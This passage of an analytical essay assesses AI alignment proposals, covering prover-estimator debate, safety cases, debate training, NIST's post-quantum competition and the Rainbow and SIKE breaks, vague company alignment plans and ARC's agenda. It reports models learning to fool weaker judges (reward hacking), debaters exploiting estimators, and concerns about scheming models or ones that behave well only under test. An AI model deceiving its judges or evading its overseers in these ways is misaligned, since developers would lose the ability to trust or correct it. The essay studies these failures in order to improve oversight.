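*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only part of a large argument, and changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice chooses a subclaim to examine further and bets on whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice also earns points at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

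Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten again, his estimate in the next round is off by about 1 point. Alice gains little from errors this small. She could win the old game because Bob couldn't find the flaw, but to win now she also has to know where it is.

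The protocol works only for arguments that are stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are arranged,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being overturned, there is at most a 4% chance that the claim becomes false. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof contains an error could be as high as 100%.

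The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, she comes out ahead whatever Bob does.
- For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average winnings low, even if her argument is unstable. He needs only moderately more computation than she does.

An honest Alice with an unstable argument can therefore lose, so people might now reject a true answer, whereas before they might have trusted a false one. This is much safer, because the developers can decline to act on a rejected answer.

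Stability is the kind of condition Lakatos wanted, because it explains the counterexample. Obfuscation works on arguments that a single hidden flaw can ruin, and such arguments aren't very stable. Stability is also close to what Barnes and Christiano said about robust arguments in 2020, so the limit they described remains, but it now has an exact definition and a protocol that works within it. The protocol's usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions settled by a lot of noisy evidence will have them, and that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical questions.

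Other people could find a mistake in the theorem because it was exact. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and corrected it by using the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

The corrected theorem still leaves a large gap between theory and practice. The bound on Bob's extra computation contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. The proof also builds Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because every step requires the true answers. It therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

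Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could also use the same term with different meanings in different subclaims. Prover-estimator debate doesn't catch this, although the older protocol did through cross-examination. They hope that someone will combine cross-examination with the new protocol. Until then, anyone who claims that debate survives all the known objections is relying on two versions at once, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about iterated amplification.

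Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether the second debater is necessary. They object that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of which tells the truth. In their alternative, a single AI proves its answer to a checker. One version works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If that share is 1%, the checker needs on the order of 100 of those judgements. This condition resembles stability, so the second debater may add least in the cases where prover-estimator debate works best. However, their method needs a precise description of the computation, which an argument in ordinary language doesn't provide.

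### What the safety case still lacks

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety-case sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. They imagine an AI that does research for up to 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument that this is safe has four main claims.

| Claim | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play the game well | A guarantee that they aren't avoiding some winning moves. The view that this is the main danger is "mostly a hunch" |
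| The game rewards correct answers | Evidence that the arguments are stable, and that the judges have no serious biases |
| The AI goes on behaving this way once it is in use | A check that training continues properly during use |
| The few errors that remain can't cause a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a reason to think the AI can't spread them over several runs |

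The theorem about prover-estimator debate supports only parts of the first two claims: that a good Bob needn't use far more computation than Alice, and that hiding an error brings no advantage. The researchers leave the evidence boxes for stability and the hunch blank. They think good human judgement will be among the hardest things to secure.

The third and fourth claims depend on the setting more than on the debate. Continued training can correct an AI that makes occasional mistakes, but comes too late if one mistake is catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the sketch to situations where serious harm would require many bad actions. They have early ideas for more dangerous settings but are far from confident in them.

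Critics can also use the parts of the case that are still blank. If someone showed that ordinary research questions rarely have stable arguments, that would damage a specific part of the case, and its proposers couldn't deny relying on stability.

### Debate in training

The most encouraging result of 2026 came from a simple version of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was correct. The solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, attacking each solution before the judge decided.

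With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers instead of a judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the longer reliability more important than the two-point gain in accuracy. On most real tasks nobody has the correct answers, so nobody would know when to stop training.

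Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers limited it to 150 words, which worked but left less room for a careful explanation. By Lakatos's standard, the limit is closer to a patch than an explanation, since a brief critic can still exploit the judge's other biases. The researchers expect that debate training will probably end with the players fooling the judge unless developers restrict them somehow, and they want a less crude way to do it.

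This experiment doesn't test the answer to obfuscated arguments, because the judge could read each solution in full. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did train models in prover-estimator debate, using questions about passages several thousand words long. The training failed, with debaters exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into exchanges that gave the judge no information. Guan and Hou conclude that training doesn't reliably reach the good strategies the theory describes, and that the small size of their models isn't the only reason.

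Guan and Hou's result is a fair warning, since the theorem doesn't cover training, but it is weak evidence against the whole family. They used a model with one billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and at most 100 rounds of training. They also changed the estimator's reward. In the written protocol, Bob loses whatever Alice wins, but they trained him to match a stronger AI's verdicts on the subclaims. Because the version that failed was similar to the written protocol but not the same, a proposer can reasonably ask for a test with the original rules and a more capable model.

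Other experiments, which did not train the debaters, tested when debate helps a judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check what the critic says. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal round helped when they trained against a weaker judge.

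The results above come from AI judges. An October 2026 experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed each participant a single debate and found the difference its title describes. If this result holds up, tests with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate can help people.

### What repeated failures show

Even if several versions of a scheme fail, its proposer can still claim that some version works. How much the failures should count against that claim depends on how common working versions would be and on who chose the versions that failed.

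The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for debate or any other real scheme. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a tenth of a family's versions work and a 50% chance that none do. If a tenth work, a version picked at random fails with probability 0.9, and n random versions all fail with probability 0.9^n. If none work, they are certain to fail. After n failures, the chance that the family contains working versions is

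0.9^n / (0.9^n + 1)

Five failures lower it from 50% to about 37%, and twenty lower it to about 11%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that a tenth of versions work in the hopeful case. If only one in a thousand did, twenty random failures would lower the observer's estimate only from 50% to 49.5%. Random testing provides almost no evidence about whether a rare good version exists, though it provides some about how hard one would be to find.

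In practice, critics choose versions they expect to break rather than picking them at random. If a critic looks only at versions that would fail whether or not the family is any good, the estimate should stay at 50% no matter how many fail.

Proposers put forward their best candidate rather than a random version. Suppose that candidate would have an even chance of working if a tenth of the family works. Its failure alone lowers the estimate to 33%, further than five random failures do. The failure of a careful repair is also stronger evidence against the family than a random failure, because the repair's designers knew about the earlier counterexamples and it should have had a better chance of working. A repaired scheme, like a revised cipher, needs new attacks because it was designed with the old ones in mind. Surviving the new attacks is stronger evidence that it works than surviving the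 old ones.

Versions also inherit parts from one another. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes its debate agenda as "a fork of a longer-standing series of ideas" that includes the 2018 paper. If five versions fail because of one shared part, they count as little more than a single failure, which would lower the estimate only to about 47%. But if every version in the family needs that part, the critic has found an objection to the whole family, and the observer no longer needs to count failures.

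## What must a cryptographer publish before an attack counts?

Cryptographers have argued about broken versions and repairs for longer than alignment researchers have, and they have written rules for it. In *My research methodology*, Christiano compares his method with the early days of cryptography, when cryptographers began with a "story about how someone learns something about your secret". These stories gradually became formal definitions such as semantic security, which requires, roughly, that an eavesdropper learn nothing from an encrypted message except perhaps its length. Cryptographers still use informal stories when they need a new definition.

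In the comments, Wei Dai asked why this history didn't make Christiano "a lot more pessimistic" about alignment, as it had Dai. Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might change his mind if he went through concrete cases where people's analyses were wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He had the impression that theorists can usually describe a possible attack on a practical system in advance, and that systems fail mainly because people don't give security much priority. Yudkowsky thought that even a comparison to insecure software was too optimistic, because programmers at least know how to avoid the common security holes.

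The following year, two cases of the kind Christiano had asked for arose in a competition with strict rules about what proposers must publish.

### What NIST required

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit schemes that could withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could factor big numbers quickly, which would break RSA and several other schemes in everyday use. NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* lists what each submission had to contain:

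- a complete written specification, with every equation and table needed to implement the scheme, and reasons for the important design decisions
- concrete values for all adjustable parameters, such as the number of equations
- a security definition and a claimed strength for each set of values
- a summary of known attacks, with an estimate of what each would cost
- test inputs and the exact outputs they should produce
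- measurements of speed and memory use
- a statement of the scheme's advantages and limitations.

A parameter set is a set of values for a cryptographic scheme, and it corresponds to a version of an alignment scheme with every free variable settled. Strength levels run from 1, the lowest, to 5. At level 1, breaking the cryptographic scheme should be about as hard as finding the key of AES-128, a standard cipher.

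Some of the rules were meant to help attackers. NIST encouraged submitters to include deliberately weak parameter sets, so that critics could see how the parameters affect known attacks. Submitters also had to explain where any constants came from, to help rule out a hidden back door.

According to NIST's *Requirements for the Submission Packages* (2017), packages also had to include source code and arrive by 30 November 2017. Teams that submitted two months early could learn what was missing and fix it. After the deadline, teams could make changes only at specified times during the evaluation. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Releases Four PQC Algorithms For Standardization* (2023) reports that NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 into the first round. NIST put the 69 online for public comment, and 26 advanced to the second round in January 2019. In its *Evaluation Criteria* (2017), NIST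 promised to publish its own analyses and strongly encouraged outsiders to publish theirs.

NIST's submitters had to supply all the detail before anyone attacked, unlike builders in the builder-breaker game or entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest, so critics didn't have to guess what they meant. An attack counted if it required clearly fewer resources than the submitter had claimed, even if the critic hadn't carried it out.

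### Rainbow

Rainbow is a digital signature scheme that Ding and Schmidt proposed in 2005. A signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. By 2022 it was one of three signature schemes among NIST's finalists.

A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic polynomials. To sign a message, the owner must find inputs for which the polynomials produce values computed from that message. This is very hard in general, but the owner knows a hidden structure that makes it easy. Part of that structure is a set of inputs for which every polynomial equals zero.

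Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, found a shortcut to one of these hidden inputs. The level 1 parameter set from the second round has 64 equations in 96 unknowns, each of which can take 16 values. The attacker picks an input at random and uses it to derive 64 extra equations that are linear, and so easy to handle. About one time in 15, at least one of the hidden inputs satisfies all of them. The linear equations eliminate most of the unknowns and leave a system of 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns. Beullens's laptop took 3 hours and 32 minutes to solve one such system, so the average attack takes

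15.06 guesses × 3.53 hours ≈ 53 hours

Once the attacker has one hidden input, the rest of the secret key follows quickly.

Beullens estimated the cost of attacking all six parameter sets from the last two rounds, counted in elementary logical operations.

| Parameter set | Best earlier attack | Beullens's best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Second round, level 1 | 2^123 | 2^61 |
| Second round, level 3 | 2^151 | 2^131 |
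| Second round, level 5 | 2^191 | 2^164 |
| Third round, level 1 | 2^127 | 2^69 |
| Third round, level 3 | 2^177 | 2^157 |
| Third round, level 5 | 2^226 | 2^206 |

The designers had already enlarged Rainbow slightly for the third round, after other researchers showed that an old attack was more efficient than people had thought. The larger level 1 set takes 256 times as much computation to break as the old one. The attack would take about a year and a half on the same laptop, or a few days on a hundred of them.

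Breaking the level 3 and level 5 parameter sets is still far beyond any computer, so a software library removed only the level 1 sets, as GitLab's *oqs's Post-Quantum Signature scheme Rainbow level I parametersets broken* records. But the estimated computation needed to attack the larger sets has also fallen, by a factor of about a million or more, and it could fall again.

Beullens agreed that Rainbow's designers could in principle have moved to a larger version. In Beullens's analysis, the third-round level 3 parameter set seemed strong enough to serve as a new level 1, but signatures would be 2.5 times as large and public keys 4.4 times as large. That would make Rainbow less efficient than Oil and Vinegar, the older and simpler scheme on which it is based, and none of the new attacks seemed to work against Oil and Vinegar. So there was apparently no reason to prefer a repaired Rainbow.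 IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* reports that Rainbow "did not make the cut" because of the attack.

This verdict is more useful than "broken" or "not broken". A repaired version of Rainbow probably escaped the attack, but the scheme still lost because the repair removed its advantage over its nearest rival.

### SIKE

SIKE lets two computers agree on a secret key while others listen. It uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and isogenies, which are certain maps from one curve to another. Each side keeps an isogeny secret and publishes the curve it leads to. Working out the isogeny from the two curves alone is believed to be hard. But to arrive at the same key, each side must also publish where its isogeny sends certain points, called torsion points.

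Researchers were uneasy about this extra information long before anyone could exploit it against SIKE. De Quehen, Kutas and colleagues, in *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants* (2020), used it to break some relatives of SIKE, but stressed that their results revealed no weakness in SIKE itself. In February 2022, *Faulty isogenies* noted that people had "long suspected" that the information could help an attacker, though nobody had found an efficient attack for someone who only listens.

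Five months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published their attack on SIDH. *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), a thread that a user called Doge Protocol started on NIST's public forum, quotes their timings on a single processor core: 62 minutes for the level 1 parameter set, 2 hours 19 minutes for level 2, 8 hours 15 minutes for level 3, and 20 hours 37 minutes for level 5. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) emphasised that this was "not a theoretical attack". The same code took minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

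Larger parameters couldn't protect SIKE, because going from level 1 to level 5 made the attack only 20 times slower. For the third-round version of Rainbow, the same step multiplies the computation needed for Beullens's attack by 2^137.

The remaining option was to change the design. David Jao, who co-invented the protocol behind SIKE, replied on the forum within 15 minutes that the result was legitimate. The attack seemed to rely on detailed knowledge of the curve that everyone starts from, so he mentioned a possible tweak in which each user would start from a random curve. He didn't claim that this would work, and he warned that "attacks always get better, never worse" and that the reliance on the starting curve might turn out to be spurious. Eleven days later, another cryptographer pointed the forum to a two-page paper that claimed to break the tweaked version. According to *MCSI* (2026),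 a later paper removed the attack's remaining restrictions, and SIKE's team withdrew the scheme from the competition.

Jao's reply is a good model for anyone whose proposed scheme is attacked. He accepted the counterexample, named one specific repair, identified the assumption it depended on, and left the burden of proof on anyone defending the repair.

The SIKE case partly supports both sides of the exchange between Dai and Christiano. Theorists had pointed to the right weakness in advance, as Christiano would expect. But SIKE still reached the fourth round of a competition in which experts had spent years looking for flaws, which seems closer to Dai's worry.

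### Parameter sets, schemes and ideas

An attack can break a parameter set, a whole scheme, or the idea on which the scheme rests.

| What breaks | What the critic has shown | Example | Counterpart in training on human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parameter set | These particular values are weaker than claimed | Rainbow at level 1 | The deleted test, which breaks two versions out of twelve |
| A scheme | No practical choice of values helps | SIKE | A harm that no rater would ever recognise |
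| An underlying idea | The problem that was supposed to be hard is easy | Factoring, for anyone with a large quantum computer | A proof that people can't supervise AIs more capable than themselves by any method |

Neither of the 2022 attacks broke an underlying idea. For SIKE, *A New Characteristic-Uniform Model for Elliptic Curves* (2026) says that the attacks invalidate a particular public key design but leave the mathematics of isogenies intact. CSIDH, another key-agreement scheme, also uses isogenies but publishes no torsion points, and *MCSI* describes it as unaffected by the attacks. Cryptographers could tell that CSIDH was safe from this attack because they knew which published information the attack used. The equivalent check in alignment is to ask which settings a counterexample depends on.

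SIKE's failure did not show that isogenies were finished, but it would have been a mistake to defend SIKE on the ground that isogenies were still sound. Someone proposing an alignment scheme makes a similar mistake if, after it is broken, they retreat from "this version works" to "the family deserves research" and carry on as if nothing had happened.

### The competition in 2026

NIST chose four schemes in 2022, one for encryption and three for signatures, and then opened a separate competition for more signature schemes. On 14 May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced the nine still in it. The teams may again submit updated specifications and code, which NIST calls "tweaks", and the round should last about two years. The nine include SQIsign, which is based on isogenies, and Oil and Vinegar itself, along with several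 of its relatives, so both ideas behind the schemes that failed in 2022 are still in use.

Attackers in this competition usually specify exactly which versions they have broken. In *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, Ran (2025) announced an attack on Oil and Vinegar and two related schemes, listed the computation required for individual parameter sets, and added that sets not on the list "are not affected". PQShield records such results in a public log, *History*, where it marks one parameter set of the MAYO scheme as broken and puts a warning on one Oil and Vinegar set whose estimated security has dropped but is still above the threshold.

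Complete specifications haven't ended arguments about better versions. SNOVA, another relative of Oil and Vinegar, uses matrices in place of single numbers to make keys smaller. Its designers changed some parameters after early attacks. Le, Bros and colleagues (2025) then reported in *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack* that all the parameters updated for the second round were broken. When Le, Bros and colleagues (2026) sent their analysis to NIST's forum in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, one of the designers replied that SNOVA's security "can be fully restored" with some changes to the parameters.

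That reply may well be right about the attacks known so far. But NIST says in its criteria that it is concerned about schemes made by repeatedly patching older, broken ones, and SNOVA's designers acknowledge that its extra structure gives attackers more to work with. *On the Security of Round 2 SNOVA* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's remark that the scheme's "history of attacks" is a reason to doubt it more than its relatives. NIST still let SNOVA into the third round. The designers must submit exact new parameters, so critics will be able to test the claim that the changes restore security. Someone who says that "a refined version" of an alignment scheme would work has given critics nothing comparable to test.

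### Where the comparison fails

Christiano hopes for strong arguments that an alignment scheme is safe, rather than a proof, backed by years in which people look for a plausible failure story and don't find one. A similar record of failed attacks is the main reason to trust a cipher. But a scheme can also go years without a successful attack because few people are trying. Beullens writes that research on attacks against the Rainbow signature scheme seemed to have settled down after 2008, and that new attacks appeared once Rainbow entered NIST's competition and people had a reason to look for them. Few people attack alignment schemes, so those schemes could go unbroken for the same reason.

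The two fields differ most over what counts as a break. NIST's submitters had to choose a security definition from a short list. For signatures, the standard definition says roughly that nobody without the secret key can forge a signature, even after seeing genuine signatures on messages of their choice. Christiano admits that the statement of the alignment problem is "incredibly imprecise" by comparison, since nobody has settled what makes a failure story plausible or what a scheme may assume about the world. Cohen's BoMAI comes closer to cryptography's precision than most schemes, with a theorem and a list of assumptions, but people who accepted the theorem still disagreed about whether the system would be safe.

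Breaks in cryptography are also easy to check. Anyone can generate a fresh key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes how outsiders rewrote the attack on SIKE in different software within days. Nobody has a test like this for whether a capable AI is deceiving its developers, because there is nothing like the secret key to check an honest-looking answer against.

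Small experiments are also more informative about cryptographic schemes than about alignment schemes. Beullens tried 4,000 random guesses against Rainbow and found that 242 were good, close to the predicted 266. He could then estimate how much computation would be needed for attacks far too large to run. An alignment researcher can test a scheme on a small model, but a model too weak to fool its raters provides little evidence about one that can.

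Publishing the code also settles less in alignment than in cryptography. NIST's test values work because a correct implementation, given the same inputs and the same random numbers, must produce the same outputs. The code for training an AI determines how the AI learns, but nobody can tell from reading it what the AI will do. Christiano points out that most ways of avoiding deceptive AI depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how they change as they grow. If the complete training code of an approval scheme were published, the proposer could no longer say that a critic had attacked the wrong version, but the critic would still have to argue about whether the AI learns to delete failing tests.

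Christiano gave Dai another reason to doubt the comparison. A cipher has to withstand enemies who already exist, but alignment seemed to Christiano to be more about not creating an enemy, and he wasn't sure that the two contests work the same way. The difference could make alignment easier, since a scheme that never produces a hostile AI doesn't have to defeat one. It could also make a failure harder to recover from. NIST could drop SIKE and turn to other candidates, but a hostile AI might resist being replaced.

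## Does vagueness shield a scheme or leave room for design?

NIST could reject any submission that came without parameters and code. Nobody has that power over alignment schemes, so a proposer can stay vague as long as colleagues and funders tolerate it. Some researchers think new ideas need that freedom, while others think it keeps weak schemes under consideration.

### The case for leaving details open

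New ideas often start as hunches. In 2019, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, published a series of posts urging people to ask each other for specific examples. One reader objected that experts often hold their knowledge as loose associations, built up through long practice. After about 20 interviews with such people, the reader had concluded that asking for specifics straight away was often a mistake, and that it worked better to collect several vague statements first and then look for the separate parts of the idea. The reader also warned that people pressed for details may defend an argument that isn't their real reason, or simply give up, so the questioner feels victorious without having learned anything about the idea.

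Another reader argued that examples can mislead even when a claim is right. The discussion was about the economist Robin Hanson's claim that, on average, health insurance doesn't make people healthier. The writer of the series gave the example of an insured man who has heart surgery at 60, but who would have had the same operation without insurance and paid it off later. The reader preferred the example of an insured woman who sees a doctor about a minor complaint and catches a dangerous infection there. The surgery helps the man and the visit harms the woman, so the two examples suggest different reasons for the same claim. Refuting either example wouldn't refute the claim, because the evidence for it is statistics about many people. A proposer who illustrates a family of schemes with a single version risks misleading readers in the same way.

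The writer replied that Hanson didn't need to have an example ready, only to be able to produce one easily if asked. The point of asking was to expose claims that have no clear meaning. This seems right. An example shows that a claim means something, but breaking the example doesn't refute the claim, so the two sides have little left to disagree about.

Proposers also say they can't specify how to train systems that don't exist yet. They can't predict the fine details, but the broad outline has been easier. In 2016, before the network design behind today's language models existed, Christiano guessed that powerful AI might come from a large neural network with simple mechanisms for memory and attention, trained by reinforcement learning. He thinks this describes the AI of 2026 well. A scheme written at that level of detail could still apply today, while one that relied on a particular network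 from 2016 would be obsolete.

A demand for detail can also change what people work on. Some parts of alignment are easy to write as mathematics or score automatically, but others, such as what an AI should want, are not. If only exact proposals are taken seriously, researchers will tend to work on whatever is easiest to specify, whether or not it matters most.

### The case that vagueness protects weak schemes

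Yudkowsky made the case for detail in a 2012 post, *SotW: Be Specific*, after watching two investors question start-up founders on stage. One founder said his software was "providing the better connections for people". That description also fits Facebook and the telegraph, so nobody could have shown it was wrong.

Yudkowsky suggests that a description is specific enough when listeners can use it to check the disputed points. Another founder, asked how his company differed from a rival called MixPanel, said it was a "platform" and already had revenue. The investors learned only near the end that customers could use it to measure, for example, the page views of people who had spent more than $200. Yudkowsky thought that would have been a perfectly good answer at the start. Vagueness can hurt a good idea too, because people who might have supported it can't tell it from an empty one.

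His test requires only the details that bear on the dispute. This is close to the Alignment Research Center's rule that either side must be able to add detail on request.

A proposer who won't add detail gains an unfair advantage. If the proposer can reinterpret a scheme after every attack, the scheme survives whether or not it would work, so its survival is not evidence that it would work. Critics also have to do almost all the work. "Train the AI on human approval" takes one sentence to write and has twelve versions. Leaving ten more choices open, with two options each, would raise that to 12,288 versions with no extra work for the proposer.

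People can leave a scheme vague without acting in bad faith. If they want it to work, they may avoid the details because working them out would force them to notice a problem. The vagueness does the most harm when somebody is about to act on the scheme.

### Company plans as targets

The LessWrong post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* states that every AI company's alignment plan depends on using AI to solve alignment. In 2023 OpenAI announced such a plan, called "superalignment". The company aimed to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and have it work out how to align far more capable systems. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked why OpenAI expected to be able to align that first AI. OpenAI meant to go in small steps so that no AI was much smarter than its overseer. Mowshowitz thought this would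 help but not solve the hard part.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with the superalignment team, defended a similar approach in 2024. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he agrees that current techniques won't work on superhuman systems. He describes a "default" plan for how developers will "muddle through", and says he is optimistic partly because researchers still have many easy improvements to make. By describing the plan as muddling through, he admits that its later steps are unspecified.

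Yudkowsky and Soares argue against plans like these in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One question they address in the chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" is whether people can "just direct AI to solve the problem for us", as the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11* puts it. Their main objection is that an AI able to solve alignment would already be capable enough to be dangerous, so somebody would have to align it first. This objection doesn't depend on how a company organises its research, because every version of the plan needs a capable researcher. It fails only if AIs too weak to be dangerous can do the work, which advocates of small steps are counting on.

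In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a presentation by Yann LeCun on making AI "submissive" has so few specifics that it is hard to critique. They call this a common problem with alignment plans, but they critique the outline anyway. They also consider the hope of Elon Musk's company xAI that an AI devoted to truth would be safe. They doubt that xAI could give an AI this goal, and they argue that even if it could, the AI would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

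Reviewers complained that the book itself lacked detail. One wrote in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he had expected a detailed account of why current attempts at AI safety are likely to fail, and had not found it. Kraus (2025) stated his conclusion in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Clara Collier insisted in her review for the magazine *Asterisk* that "details matter". In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defender of the book agreed, but was disappointed by her review and preferred critics who had argued over particulars without losing track of the big picture.

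*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records a dispute over the burden of proof between the philosopher William MacAskill and a defender of the book. The defender accused MacAskill of wanting humanity to stake everything on one option. MacAskill answered that he wants society to have more options, and that the book comes closer to relying on a single one. The defender also argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything necessary will go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the companies' plans. It is a strong reason to demand better evidence before building a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that any particular plan would fail.

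Some defenders want critics to attack a stronger version of a scheme. One commenter, replying to a list of objections to superalignment, said that critics should assume a company that is sincerely trying to make the plan work and has some lead over its rivals. Under that assumption, most of the objections lost their force, though the commenter still found one strong. The assumption is right for judging whether any version of the plan could work, but a critic who is predicting what will happen and ignores a company's haste may be assessing a version that nobody will build.

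Another defence concedes that the plan may fail. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a critic compares the companies to engineers who build rockets out of wood and have no idea what material would survive the heat, but point out that they have progressed from maple to oak. He then gives the best reply he can think of for them, which is that the plan may well fail and kill everyone, but if this company doesn't build superintelligence, another will do so with worse techniques. No counterexample to the scheme can refute that reply, because it is a claim about rival companies.

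A critic who is tired of waiting for details can supply them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, begin by writing out a rough version of the plan, based on several published ones:

- Agents of generation N, together with human researchers, study how to align generation N+1.
- Their final product is a calibrated estimate of the probability that generation N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly working towards aims of its own.
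- People hand over more of the research with each generation.
- The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming, and hopes that each gap in ability is small enough for one generation to align the next.

Even this much detail allows a simple calculation. Suppose there are ten successive generations, and each time the researchers declare the next one safe, they have a 95% chance of being right, regardless of what happened before. The chance that they are right all ten times is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small chance of error at each step can become a large one over the whole plan. Companies that object to this version can say which of its assumptions they reject.

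Companies also have less excuse for vagueness than theorists. A company has to settle every detail of the training to train a system, so by the time it does, it has a complete specification, even if nobody outside the company has seen it.

### What happened to ARC's agenda

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) followed a loosely defined agenda for several years, then made part of it exact. After its work on the SmartVault, it set out to find explanations of neural networks' behavior that a computer could use, even if people couldn't read them. If ARC could explain why an AI's plans normally keep the diamond on camera, it might detect a plan that does so for a different reason, such as a faked video.

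David Matolcsi worked on this agenda from October 2023 to January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he says that he volunteered to explain it to the public but could never describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of it. By the time he left, he gave the ambitious version about a 0% chance of working, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool, another building the road in New York, and nobody knowing what would join them.

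Matolcsi's greatest worry was what ARC called empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, so anyone explaining the network has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if they also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever testers ask it to, they would overlook a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. ARC needed a way to treat the two cases differently, and Matolcsi saw no good plan for finding one.

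He noticed that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it had solved this one. An unspecified part can protect an agenda from criticism in this way without anyone intending it, because every objection seems to concern the part nobody has worked out.

Matolcsi worked on ARC's agenda for 15 months and still warned that ARC might have answers to his objections that he had failed to understand. Outsiders have little chance of knowing whether their own objections apply. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC had also found one of its own claims hard to evaluate without a better formal definition of the arguments it wanted to use. Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, adds that it was always "a little fuzzy" what would count as explaining a model well enough. To make this more precise, ARC had chosen two practical tasks: detecting unusual causes of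 normal-looking behaviour and estimating the probability of very rare outputs.

ARC's agenda then became more exact. *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress its writer had seen since first joining ARC as an intern in 2022, and credits most of it to a more specific goal. The usual way to estimate a network's average behavior is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to do at least as well by calculating from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its matching sampling principle is that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some method of this kind performs at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

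*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, explains the difference between the two approaches with the problem of finding the average score of the numbers below 2^30. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40.

| Method | Assumption about the unchecked numbers | Estimate |
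|---|---|---|
| Sampling | They resemble the checked ones | 40 / 1,000 = 0.04 |
| Mechanistic | Their scores balance out, and the checked ones say nothing about them | 40 / 2^30 ≈ 0.00000004 |

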